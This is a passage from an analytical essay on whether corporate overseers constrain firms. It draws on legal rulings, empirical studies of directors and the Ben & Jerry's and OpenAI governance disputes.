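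Legal duty therefore gives directors a strong reason to ask for safety reports, read them and keep good minutes, but much less reason to stop a production line. The reports are still useful, because a board can't act on a danger it never hears about.

Other recent rulings have been harder on directors. Yim and colleagues contrast the Boeing decision with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, whose board allegedly took a year and a half to end illegal practices while it looked for ways to replace the revenue. The court thought this could amount to bad faith. Sidley (2026) describes a case brought after a company's bankruptcy. The court dismissed claims that the directors had ignored warnings but allowed a claim that they had never set up adequate reporting to proceed. Shareholders seem to do best when a board had no reporting system, or when it knew the company was breaking the law and let it continue.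 According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had ruled on a claim about overseeing AI risks by May 2026.

The Blue Bell suit went to trial in February 2026, the first Caremark claim to get that far. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how the company monitored warnings had drawn some skepticism from the court. A lack of insurance may partly explain why the case reached trial. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers have paid to settle many similar claims, and that Blue Bell's leaders had no such coverage.

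The law therefore adds little to an insured director's financial incentives. She could still face years of litigation and embarrassing headlines, but these would mostly harm her reputation.

### What directors lose after an accounting failure

The best-known test of whether directors face penalties for failure uses restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, followed 2,016 outside directors at 409 American companies that announced restatements between 1997 and 2001. Some companies had overstated their profits, some had understated them, and others made technical changes that nobody would blame on the board, such as those required by a new accounting rule.

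| Type of restatement | Companies | Outside directors | Left the board within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits had been overstated | 264 | 1,272 | 48% |
| Profits had been understated | 69 | 332 | 28% |
| Technical change | 76 | 412 | 19% |

In the three years before the restatement, only 14% of the directors in the first group had left. Poor results could explain some of the increase, so Suraj Srinivasan also looked at companies in the same industries that performed about as well but had not restated. They lost 33% of their outside directors, which leaves a gap of 15 percentage points that poor performance doesn't explain.

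Directors of companies that had overstated profits also lost 25% of their seats on other boards. Both kinds of loss were greater after more serious restatements. They were also greater for audit committee members, who were directly responsible for the accounts, than for colleagues who sat on the same boards and went through the same scandal. Both differences are what one would expect if people were assigning blame.

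Legal penalties were rare. Lawsuits named only 78 of the 2,016 directors, and most of those 78 had sold shares while the accounts were wrong. Audit committee members were no more likely to be sued than other directors. No director had paid any part of the settlements whose terms Srinivasan could find. The SEC did not cite outside directors when it took action against these companies.

Srinivasan could not tell whether directors were pushed out or chose to leave. Some may have quit to avoid the extra work and risk, which would make the penalty look larger than it was. In some cases, the audit committee may also have found the error that led to the restatement.

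Even taken at face value, these losses are too small to make the director in the example object. If a scandal costs her 25% of her other seats, she loses $500,000 instead of $2 million. A 15-point rise in her risk of losing her present seat costs her at most another $180,000. Objecting would then pay only if the chance of a scandal were above about 70%. A disaster that kills people might well cost her more than an ordinary restatement, but it would have to cost her several times as much before a modest risk changed her vote.

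### Directors who vote no in China

Srinivasan's evidence covers what happens to directors after a failure, but it doesn't show that objecting in advance helps them. To study that, researchers need to know how each director voted.

Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, had this information for public companies in China from 2004 to 2012. They compared directors on the same board considering the same proposal. This addresses the possibility that directors who object might simply sit on the boards of worse companies.

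"Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors" (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) found that directors were more likely to dissent if they had more of their career ahead of them, judged by age, or more reputation to protect. This is good evidence for the reputation view, because if directors cared only about their fees, those near retirement would have the least to lose by objecting. Younger directors would object more only if they expected it to help them later.

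Dissent apparently helped these directors, who went on to hold more outside directorships and faced a lower risk of punishment by regulators. They may have been more capable people who would have won those seats anyway, and comparing votes within a board can't completely rule this out.

Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* explains that independent directors in China lack a board majority and can't veto proposals that need one. Jiang and colleagues found that their dissent improved companies mainly by alerting shareholders, lenders and regulators, who then responded. A public objection can therefore constrain a firm even when the objector loses the vote.

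### Who wants to hire a strict director?

The main objection to this view is that directors need a good reputation among the people who hire directors, and those people may prefer someone agreeable. Fama and Jensen themselves thought it natural for managers to nominate the outside members of a well-run board. They also thought directors use their seats to show that they can work within a system of checks. A chief executive could easily take this as a sign that a director won't make trouble.

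Some Chinese evidence supports the objection. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* examines the formal opinions that independent directors issue about their companies. Investors valued directors who monitored well, but the job market did not reward them in the long run, probably because controlling shareholders often decide who gets a seat. The job-market result conflicts with the extra directorships that Jiang and colleagues found, perhaps because this study measured opinions and theirs measured votes. *Courtesy calls for reciprocity* found that first-time directors who valued the appointment highly repaid the company by being less independent.

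Fama and Jensen reply that companies that choose weak directors make worse decisions, and then competitors overtake them or someone buys them and replaces the board. This is plausible over decades, but these consequences may come too late to influence a director deciding how to vote next week.

A better reply is that some boards want strict directors, particularly when they need to win back investors' trust. In a study that Srinivasan cites, Coles and Hoi found that directors whose companies rejected takeover defences were three times as likely to gain further board seats as directors whose companies adopted them. Takeover defences protect managers from losing their jobs, so the market seems to have rewarded directors who put shareholders first. But American shareholders may have had more say over who got a seat than shareholders in China.

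If so, whether objecting helps a director's career depends on how many boards want strict directors. This can reinforce itself, because ambitious people try to become known for objecting when most boards want strict directors and learn to keep quiet when few do.

Reputation also depends on who hears about the objection. American companies rarely publish how individual directors voted. When a director objects, usually only her colleagues and the managers whose plan she opposed know about it, and another company may call those same people for a reference.

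## The view that overseers close to the firm oversee it better

The arguments from personal gain and from reputation both depend on an overseer knowing there is something to object to, and often she doesn't. The firm runs the tests, keeps the accounts and writes the papers for the meeting, so a committee that wants to know whether a product is dangerous usually has to ask the people who want to sell it. Those people talk more freely to someone they trust. A director who has known the managers for years may hear about a problem months before a stranger would, and will have a better idea of what to ask next. If so, a rule that replaces her with a stranger could make oversight worse.

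People who defend close overseers argue that objections from uninformed overseers are of little use, and that a board can lose access to information by being strict. They can make this argument even if friends object less readily than strangers do.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will approve his proposal because anything she picked herself might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority. The paper gives a board of directors and its management as one example of such a pair.

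In their model, both sides spend effort learning which projects are good. The overseer learns enough to choose for herself with probability E. When she doesn't, the managers propose their own favourite if they have found one, which happens with probability e, and she approves it. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is what her favourite project is worth to her and α is the fraction of B that she gets, on average, from the managers' favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α congruence.

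Suppose B is 100, and a busy overseer has E at 20% while the managers have e at 80%. She expects 20 + 64α. If she studies harder and raises E to 50%, the managers know she will overrule them more often, so they put less work into finding projects. If e falls to, say, 50%, she expects 50 + 25α. Studying harder then lowers her expected payoff from 77.6 to 72.5 when α is 0.9, but raises it from 52 to 62.5 when α is 0.5. In this example, she does better to leave the managers alone only if their aims match hers closely enough to put α above about 0.77.

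The model assumes that the managers' favourite plan is better for the overseer than doing nothing, so she approves it without knowing what it involves. An overseer charged with protecting the public may not be able to assume this. If she expects an unexplained plan to do more harm than good, she should refuse it, and if the default is no release, the managers then have to explain themselves to get anything approved. An uninformed overseer gives the managers real authority only if she would rather approve than wait. Urgency and overload make her more likely to approve. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who first look at the annual report when it arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it.

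### Why a chief executive tells a strict board less

Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, asked what happens when the overseer's information comes from the person she oversees. Their starting point is that a board both advises the chief executive and monitors him. The argument runs as follows:

1. The chief executive knows things about the firm that the board doesn't, and he wants somewhat different things from the shareholders.
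2. If he tells the board what he knows, he gets better advice, which he values.
3. An informed board also monitors him more intensively, and may stop him doing what he wants.
4. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so telling it things is riskier. If it is tough enough, he keeps quiet, and it has less to work with in both jobs.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can make a friendly board better for shareholders. Suppose good advice is worth $3 million to the chief executive, and he would give up $10 million to stop the board from overruling his favourite acquisition. Shareholders gain $20 million from the advice if he shares what he knows, and $30 million if the board overrules him.

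| Board | Chance it overrules him if he keeps quiet | Chance if he shares | Expected cost to him of sharing | His choice | Shareholders' expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 20% | $1 million | Shares | $26 million |
| Moderate | 15% | 40% | $2.5 million | Shares | $32 million |
| Strict | 20% | 80% | $6 million | Keeps quiet | $6 million |

The moderate board overrules the chief executive twice as often as the strict one because he shares information with it. Shareholders do best with the strictest board that he will still confide in.

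With these numbers, a friendlier board is better for shareholders only when losing the acquisition would cost the chief executive between $5 million and $30 million. If it would cost him $4 million, he would share what he knows with the strict board too, and shareholders would get $44 million. If it would cost him $40 million, he would hide what he knows from all three boards, and the strict board would be the best of them. So the argument applies to a chief executive with a moderate conflict of interest, but it gives shareholders little reason to want a friendlier board when their chief executive is concealing a fraud.

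The result also changes if the board can find things out without the chief executive. Suppose the strict board's own sources let it overrule him 70% of the time even when he kept quiet. Sharing would then raise his risk of being overruled by only 10 percentage points, costing him $1 million, so he might as well share and get the advice. A board's own information therefore makes him more willing to talk, which weakens the case for choosing his friends as directors. Davis (2019) argues in *Closing the Information Gap* that directors need their own staff for a similar reason.

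Directors can also get information from the rest of management. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Directors' Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (2019) explains how a director who knows other executives might verify what the chief executive tells her and learn how well he does the job. She would be close to the firm without being close to the chief executive, whom she has to judge. He might also use those ties to entrench himself, so a lot depends on whether the other executives feel free to contradict him.

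Adams and Ferreira also compare companies that have one board with companies that have two. The chief executive's dilemma arises because the same people advise and monitor him. Giving these jobs to separate boards should ease it, provided he believes that the advisers won't pass what he tells them to the monitors.

### What friends on the board do

*Collaboration in the boardroom* (Westphal, 1999) supports the advice half of the argument. It found that a lack of social independence could make boards more involved and firms more successful, because chief executives and outside directors exchanged advice more often. This contradicts the common view that friendly boards are passive.

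The evidence on monitoring looks worse for this view. According to *Does the Rolodex Matter?*, a chief executive who belongs to the same social networks as several directors is less likely to lose his job for poor performance. The finding held after controlling for the chief executive's ability and for the better information that connected boards have, which counts against the explanation that friends keep him because they know the bad results weren't his fault.

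Both findings can be true. In *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) found a similar trade-off without looking at friendship. They examined firms where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main board committees, and so spent much of their time monitoring. These firms overpaid their executives less, manipulated their earnings less, and tied the chief executive's job more closely to results. But their boards gave weaker strategic advice, and their acquisitions did worse. The directors may have had too little time left to advise, so this doesn't show that the chief executives were hiding anything.

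A friendly director who sets out to both advise and monitor management may drop the monitoring, because advising is more likely to win seats on other boards. Emerald Publishing summarises a later survey of 760 people, in which Westphal studied who gained a board seat at a company where a fellow director was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee. Directors who monitored management more were less likely to gain such a seat. Giving advice raised the chance moderately, and ingratiation raised it much more.

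These patterns don't show what would happen if a firm replaced strangers on its board with the chief executive's friends. In their survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest that the results of many such studies reflect both how firms select directors and what the directors then do. A chief executive with good results and nothing to hide may willingly invite friends onto the board and ask their advice, while a powerful one may invite them to weaken the board. *External Networking* describes both possibilities.

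### Firms that had to add outsiders

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges then required boards to have independent majorities. To avoid the selection problem, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, compared firms that had to add outsiders with firms that already complied. They found that performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the firm and worsened where this was hard.

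The 2007 draft by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas covers 2,897 American firms between 1996 and 2005. About 36% of them did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000, and over the next five years those firms raised their share of outside directors by about 11 percentage points more than the rest. The economists measured how hard a firm was to understand by how many stock analysts followed it, how far the analysts' profit forecasts missed, and how much the analysts disagreed.

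On average, adding outsiders had no clear effect. The average hid two opposite ones. The draft's estimates for a 10-point rise in the share of outsiders, roughly one extra outsider on a board of ten, are these:

| Cost to outsiders of learning about the firm | Return on assets | Market value relative to book value (Tobin's Q) | Stock return, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9 points higher | 19% higher | 88% higher |
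| High | 3.9 points lower | 31% lower | 69% lower |

These effects are too big to take literally. One new director in ten is unlikely to add 88% to a firm's stock return over five years. The estimates assume that failing the rule in 2000 affected later performance only through the make-up of the board. But a firm without an independent audit committee may have had other weaknesses, and the same law forced firms to deal with some of those too. When the economists dropped their correction for endogeneity, the gain in return on assets at easily understood firms shrank to about a sixth. They took this as a sign that earlier studies had missed the effect, but the correction could also be picking up something besides board seats.

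The direction of the result is more believable, since it held for all three measures of performance and under several definitions of information cost. It supports part of the case for closeness, because outsiders do seem to need information to be useful, and a uniform rule about who may sit on a board ignores this. But half of the table shows outsiders improving firms, and Adams and Ferreira's explanation is not the only one that fits the other half. The outsiders may have known too little because the chief executive kept quiet, or because the business was hard to follow however much he told them. In the second case, friendlier directors would not help unless they also knew the business.

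Overseers with fewer ties to a firm may also find it easier to leave. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Stulz describes research with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Angie Low on whether outside directors quit when the firm most needs them. He calls this cost of independence economically significant.

### Banks in the financial crisis

Banks are hard for outsiders to understand, and evidence from the 2007–2008 crisis seems at first to favor insiders. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. Between January 2007 and September 2008, the average firm's shares lost 29%. Firms whose share of independent directors was 10 percentage points higher had returns about 4 points lower, after controlling for size, debt, industry and country. "Independent"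 here meant only that the director was not a full-time employee, which is a looser test than formal independence. Martins and Mateus report the same pattern among 72 listed European banks.

One possible explanation is that outside directors had approved risks they didn't understand. Erkens and colleagues tested this using firms' estimated chance of default and share volatility before the crisis. Firms with more independent boards had not taken more risk on either measure, although firms with more institutional shareholders had.

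The difference came from what boards did once the crisis began. Firms with more independent boards raised more new capital by selling shares. Selling shares after the price has collapsed is expensive for existing shareholders, but the money helps protect lenders from losses. In the three days around an announcement, the firm's shares fell by about 2.3% relative to the market, and the price of insuring its debt against default fell slightly, which indicates a gain for creditors. When Erkens and colleagues removed the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between independent boards and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

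So independent directors may well have constrained these firms, even if the result looks like failure when judged by share price alone. The firms that raised capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis, though that evidence is weaker and their later returns were no better than those of similar firms. The firms with more outsiders may simply have needed the money more. They reported larger losses on their assets, which could mean that the assets were worse or that the directors insisted on admitting the losses sooner. Accounting for those losses weakened the link between independence and raising capital but did not remove it.

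### Who benefits from the advice

In the case for friendly boards, success means serving shareholders, which is a problem for anyone worried about harm to customers or the public. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the board advises the firm, and the chief executive's conflict is with his shareholders. Suppose his favourite plan earns shareholders $30 million but does $50 million of harm to people outside the firm. A board that cares only about shareholders has no reason to stop him, so he can tell it everything and it will help him carry out the plan more efficiently. Managers may therefore be completely open with their board because nobody on it represents the people at risk.

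The chief executive might lose a great deal if a safety committee that did represent those people acted on what he told it. In the example, he hides things from everyone when he has that much to lose. Making the committee friendlier would get it more information only by making it less likely to use that information for the public. Overseers don't always lack access to information, since the Vioxx panel had the heart data months before the trial ended.

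Overseers' knowledge can still help when they would prefer not to act on it. A director who has heard about a danger finds it harder to plead ignorance in a Delaware court, and the minutes of the meeting may reach a regulator or a plaintiff. But this gives directors and managers a reason to keep awkward facts out of meetings, which is easier when they are friends.

Most of the tests cannot settle whether overseers close to the firm constrain it better, because they measure profits, share prices or the quality of acquisitions. Some of the outsiders who lowered performance at hard-to-understand firms may have made mistakes, while others may have stopped something profitable but harmful. Duchin and colleagues' figures would look the same in both cases. Creditors are the only people other than shareholders whose gains or losses this evidence covers, and they did better under more independent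 boards.

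## The view that overseers who oppose the firm are overruled or removed

An overseer can have a veto, good information and no stake in the firm, and still fail to constrain it. The owners may rewrite her committee's rules or sell whatever she is protecting. The staff may also leave, so that she controls a company with no employees.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, make this case about mission guardians, bodies with the power to put a firm's stated mission ahead of its investors' returns. Jesse Fried, who also co-wrote *Pay without Performance*, and Idan Reiter accept the usual worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. They argue that guardians may also do too much:

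1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a firm can't measure progress well enough to reward guardians for it.
2. Guardians who choose their own successors don't answer to investors, so they can make a very expensive decision without losing their seats.
3. The people who bear the cost fight back, and the mission may end up worse off than if the guardians had done nothing.

Fried and Reiter call harm to both investors and the mission "double trouble". They support the third step with two cases, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the AI company OpenAI.

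### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2021

By 1999, shares in Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont company known for progressive campaigns, had fallen by nearly half from their peak. The consumer goods group Unilever agreed to buy the company in April 2000. In its *Schedule TO* (2000), a filing with the SEC, Unilever put the price at $326 million and promised an independent board to lead on the social mission and the brand's integrity.

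*Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (Cohen, 2022) reproduces the merger agreement, which the co-founder submitted to a court. Unilever chose two of the eleven directors, the chief executive and one other. The other nine named their own successors, and Unilever could remove one of them only if a majority of that director's own group asked it to. Their positions were close to the permanent post that Madison wanted for judges. According to Food Online (2000), two board members could sue Unilever at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement.

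The board was protected, but its powers were limited. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways it reasonably judged harmful to the brand. Unilever kept control of money, operations and everything else the agreement did not give to the board.

The arrangement held for two decades, though the directors sometimes considered suing. The company released flavours supporting Barack Obama and action on climate change. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the board, it objected and Unilever kept the factory open.

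A dispute over Avi Zinger ended the peace. He had made and sold the ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Zinger kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on where they are. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

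The board had won the decision about the licence but did not control the company's website. The chief executive, who answered to Unilever, added a line to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not wanted this line and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

At least six American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter also cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value and the departure of its chief executive, Alan Jope, but these are weaker evidence. Unilever released disappointing results at about the same time as the fall, and the Business Insider headline they cite attributes it to rising commodity prices. The Reuters headline they cite for Jope's departure mentions a debacle over the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.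 That investor, Nelson Peltz, had urged Jope to end the boycott, so the licence may have played some part.

### How Unilever got around the board

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, giving him everything he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream permanently in Israel and the disputed territories, including the rights to the Hebrew brand name. The Ben & Jerry's board had tried to end his sales in the settlements by refusing to renew his licence. Because he now owned the rights, he no longer needed a licence and had a firmer right to sell there than before.

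The board sued, and the two sides settled that December. Under the settlement, as later amended, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. So the directors got at least $25 million for their cause, if Unilever paid in full. Fried and Reiter criticize them for this, saying they extracted the money through their power to hold up the firm.

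The dispute resumed when the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, chose two groups to receive the money and Unilever refused its consent. An arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), it accused Unilever of missing payments, censoring statements about Gaza and Donald Trump, and ousting a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

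In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a company called Magnum, keeping just under 20%. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted years already served, which removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight directors left and that the other two have ties to Magnum and Unilever.

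On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed most of the lawsuit. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his finding that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". He let the former directors continue their challenge to the new eligibility rules and some claims about unpaid money, so a court may still find that Magnum removed them unlawfully.

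Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors a few days later. Cohen called the appointments improper, while the company said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). By late October, Cohen and his co-founder, Jerry Greenfield, were exploring a plan to move the business into employee ownership, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale.

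### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's directors had far more power than the Ben & Jerry's board. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own replacements. In 2019, to raise money from Microsoft, it moved its business and staff into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit's directors completely controlled. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of the subsidiary.

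The directors apparently owned little or no equity in OpenAI's subsidiary, but employees shared in its profits alongside the investors, up to a cap. So OpenAI had removed one shared incentive from most of its overseers while giving it to the employees they oversaw.

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a video call. It announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fried and Reiter infer from press reports that worries about the speed of commercialisation, and the risks this might create, were at least part of the reason. Microsoft heard only minutes before the announcement. Events then moved quickly:

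- **17 November.** Greg Brockman, the board's chair, resigned in protest. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive.
- **19 November.** Despite pressure from investors and senior managers, the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team.
- **20 November.** About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it. So did the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, a director who had taken part in the dismissal.
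- **22 November.** The board agreed to reinstate Altman. Every director but one, Adam D'Angelo, agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained an observer's seat.

During the crisis, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was probably right legally, since the mission of building safe AI for humanity's benefit came before any obligation to make a profit. But the answer made sense only if destroying the company would stop its work, and Microsoft had just offered to continue that work.

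Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, later sued Altman over the company's founding promises, and the case went to trial in 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that former directors testified about Altman misleading them, which supports the reason the board gave at the time for dismissing him. The directors were under oath, but they had a reason to defend their decision. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but it was deciding his claims, so the verdict doesn't show whether the dismissal was justified.

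The testimony also bears on what kind of failure this was, because dismissal is the usual remedy when a chief executive withholds information from his board. The directors dismissed theirs, but the decision stood for five days.

### Why legal power was not enough

The OpenAI board could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, but it couldn't stop the staff from leaving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the directors value OpenAI at 100 with its staff intact and a chief executive they trust, at 40 under Altman, and at 10 if the staff leave to do the same work at Microsoft. If the staff would leave with probability *p*, dismissing Altman has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p*, or 100 − 90*p*. This exceeds the 40 from keeping him only if *p* is below two-thirds.

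On the Friday, the directors could reasonably have thought that dismissing him was worthwhile. By Monday, 91% of the staff had signed the letter, though the board's legal authority had not changed. If 91% is taken as the probability of an exodus, dismissing him was worth about 18.

Microsoft's offer made the threat believable, and the employees' stake probably made it easier to carry out. An employee who leaves alone gives up her share of future profits. If nearly everyone else is leaving, her share will soon be worth little whether she stays or not, so she loses less by joining them. The stake also gave employees a reason to want Altman back, since he had been running a fast-growing business. But loyalty to him, or anger at a decision nobody had explained, could have produced the same letter.

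At Ben & Jerry's, the obstacle to the board was the owner rather than the staff. Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website, the payments and the assets in dispute, and Magnum later rewrote the bylaws. Each of these let the owner defeat the board without winning the argument about the mission.

An owner that removes guardians faces legal fees, settlements and bad press. If the total cost is $100 million, the owner will accept any decision that costs it less than that and override the rest. This fits the history of Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever tolerated campaigning flavours and kept a factory open, but did not tolerate a decision that led state pension funds to sell its shares. On this reading, the guardians did constrain Unilever for two decades, but only on matters where accepting their decisions cost it less than overriding them. They were weakest when the stakes were high, which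 is when a firm's mission is most likely to need a guardian.

Overruling guardians also affects who replaces them. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI presumably chose its new directors partly because it expected them to behave differently, and at Ben & Jerry's the company itself announced the replacements. The new members know what happened to their predecessors, so they may avoid opposing the firm without being told to.

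### Letting investors remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch", a rule that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. Anthropic, another AI company, has such a rule for the trust that appoints most of its board. Fried and Reiter expect the rule to work mainly as a deterrent, because guardians who know that investors can remove them will avoid decisions that almost all investors would hate. They think investors would probably not use the rule when humanity really was at risk, because they would agree with the guardians or fear a public outcry.

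Investors' power to remove guardians limits what guardians can do, but the limit is looser when removal requires a larger majority. If removal takes two-thirds of the votes, guardians are safe while holders of just over a third support them. If it takes 85%, they need the support of only a little over 15%. Founders who care about the mission could hold that many votes, at least until new share issues dilute their stake. A high threshold therefore leaves guardians real freedom, but it also weakens the protection that the removal rule is meant to give investors.

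Fried and Reiter admit that the rule makes guardians more likely to do too little, and Fried told Gioino that guardians under it "can't go too far". For investors, that limit is the purpose. The rule should appeal less to anyone who hopes a guardian will stop a profitable but dangerous product, because investors and guardians are likely to disagree about that decision.

Ben & Jerry's gives some idea of what happens to a company's mission when its owner has the final say. The company told Food Processing, for *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), that it had recently taken stands on voting rights and immigration enforcement, and it was promoting Razz Up!, an anti-authoritarian flavour. Cohen says the brand has shied away from criticising the Trump administration. Both could be partly right, since an owner may welcome activism that increases sales and object only when it reduces them.

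The remedy also suits Unilever's case better than OpenAI's. A kill switch would have given Unilever a quick way out. At OpenAI, it might have deterred the board from dismissing Altman or reversed the dismissal sooner, but it would not have helped a board that was right about him. The staff could have walked out on any board, including one that investors supported.

### How much the cases prove

Fried and Reiter found only three firms that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that the sample is small and say that guardians might work well elsewhere. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

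Counting by firm makes the record look worse than counting by year. Ben & Jerry's had about twenty years without open conflict, then about five years with it, and it counts as one failure. Successes such as the Waterbury factory leave little record. Fried and Reiter also exclude firms whose controlling foundation needs the profits, because the foundation and the investors want much the same thing. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls the Danish drug maker and funds its medical grants from the company's dividends. The exclusion is sensible, but it leaves only the hardest cases in the sample.

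The claim that the mission ended up worse off depends on what would have happened otherwise. The harm is fairly clear at Ben & Jerry's on the narrow point of licensing, because Zinger went from a licence that could lapse to permanent rights. It is much less clear at OpenAI. Fried and Reiter note that Sutskever and Murati, whom they describe as among the most safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. But both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left anyway.

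The nonprofit also outlasted its directors, although in 2024 OpenAI planned to reduce it to a large shareholder without control. OpenAI dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and to halt releases through a safety committee. The attorneys general could insist on this because OpenAI had started as a charity.

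### Bad decisions and bad design

A board can have a sound structure and still make or explain a decision badly. OpenAI's directors gave the public one vague sentence about candour and gave Microsoft almost no warning. They appointed an interim chief executive who turned against them within days, and by Monday they had lost the support of one director. They might have kept enough staff to survive if they had had evidence to show them and a successor who had agreed to stay. In the example, the board needed to keep the chance of an exodus below two-thirds.

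The board probably kept its plan secret because a warning to Microsoft or the staff could have reached Altman before the vote. A board that must surprise its chief executive to dismiss him will find it hard to prepare anyone else. This counts partly against the design, because the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but relied on him and his managers for their links to staff and investors.

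The Ben & Jerry's board had discussed the settlements for at least a year and published its reason, but it still lost. Fried and Reiter argue that it had also exceeded its powers, because the merger agreement tied it to the company's historical social mission, which concerned issues such as sustainable farming and which the company's articles called nonpartisan. If they are right, a board that had kept to that mission might have lasted longer.

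*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, argues that the two-tier structure exposes a subsidiary's mission to an unchecked parent company, and that the law should place duties on the parent. This would protect guardians from owners, the opposite of what Fried and Reiter propose. Castel's ruling gives the argument some support. The Ben & Jerry's directors had a right to refuse, but he found that they couldn't go to court on the company's behalf when Unilever ignored the refusal.

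## Do independent directors restrain the chief executive who chose them?

Few boards fight as openly as those of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's did. At an ordinary listed company, most directors pass the exchange's independence test, but the chief executive has often had a say in picking them, and they approve nearly everything he proposes. If directors restrain a chief executive only when they gain by objecting, a director who owes him her seat should be a weaker check than one who doesn't, whether or not she formally counts as independent. If reputation and legal duty are incentive enough, how she got the seat shouldn't matter, as long as she is independent and has a reputation to protect.

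### What board minutes record

Boardrooms are private, so most researchers have to infer what directors do from what happens to the company afterwards. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, instead read the board minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Each company provided a year's records from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes include what each person said, and cover 402 board and committee meetings and 2,459 decisions and updates.

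Boards rejected or amended the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of votes, and in 1% of votes on business matters. In 99% of cases, managers gave the directors only one option. When one firm lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the replacement himself and then informed the board. The directors' only vote was on the legal papers, two meetings later.

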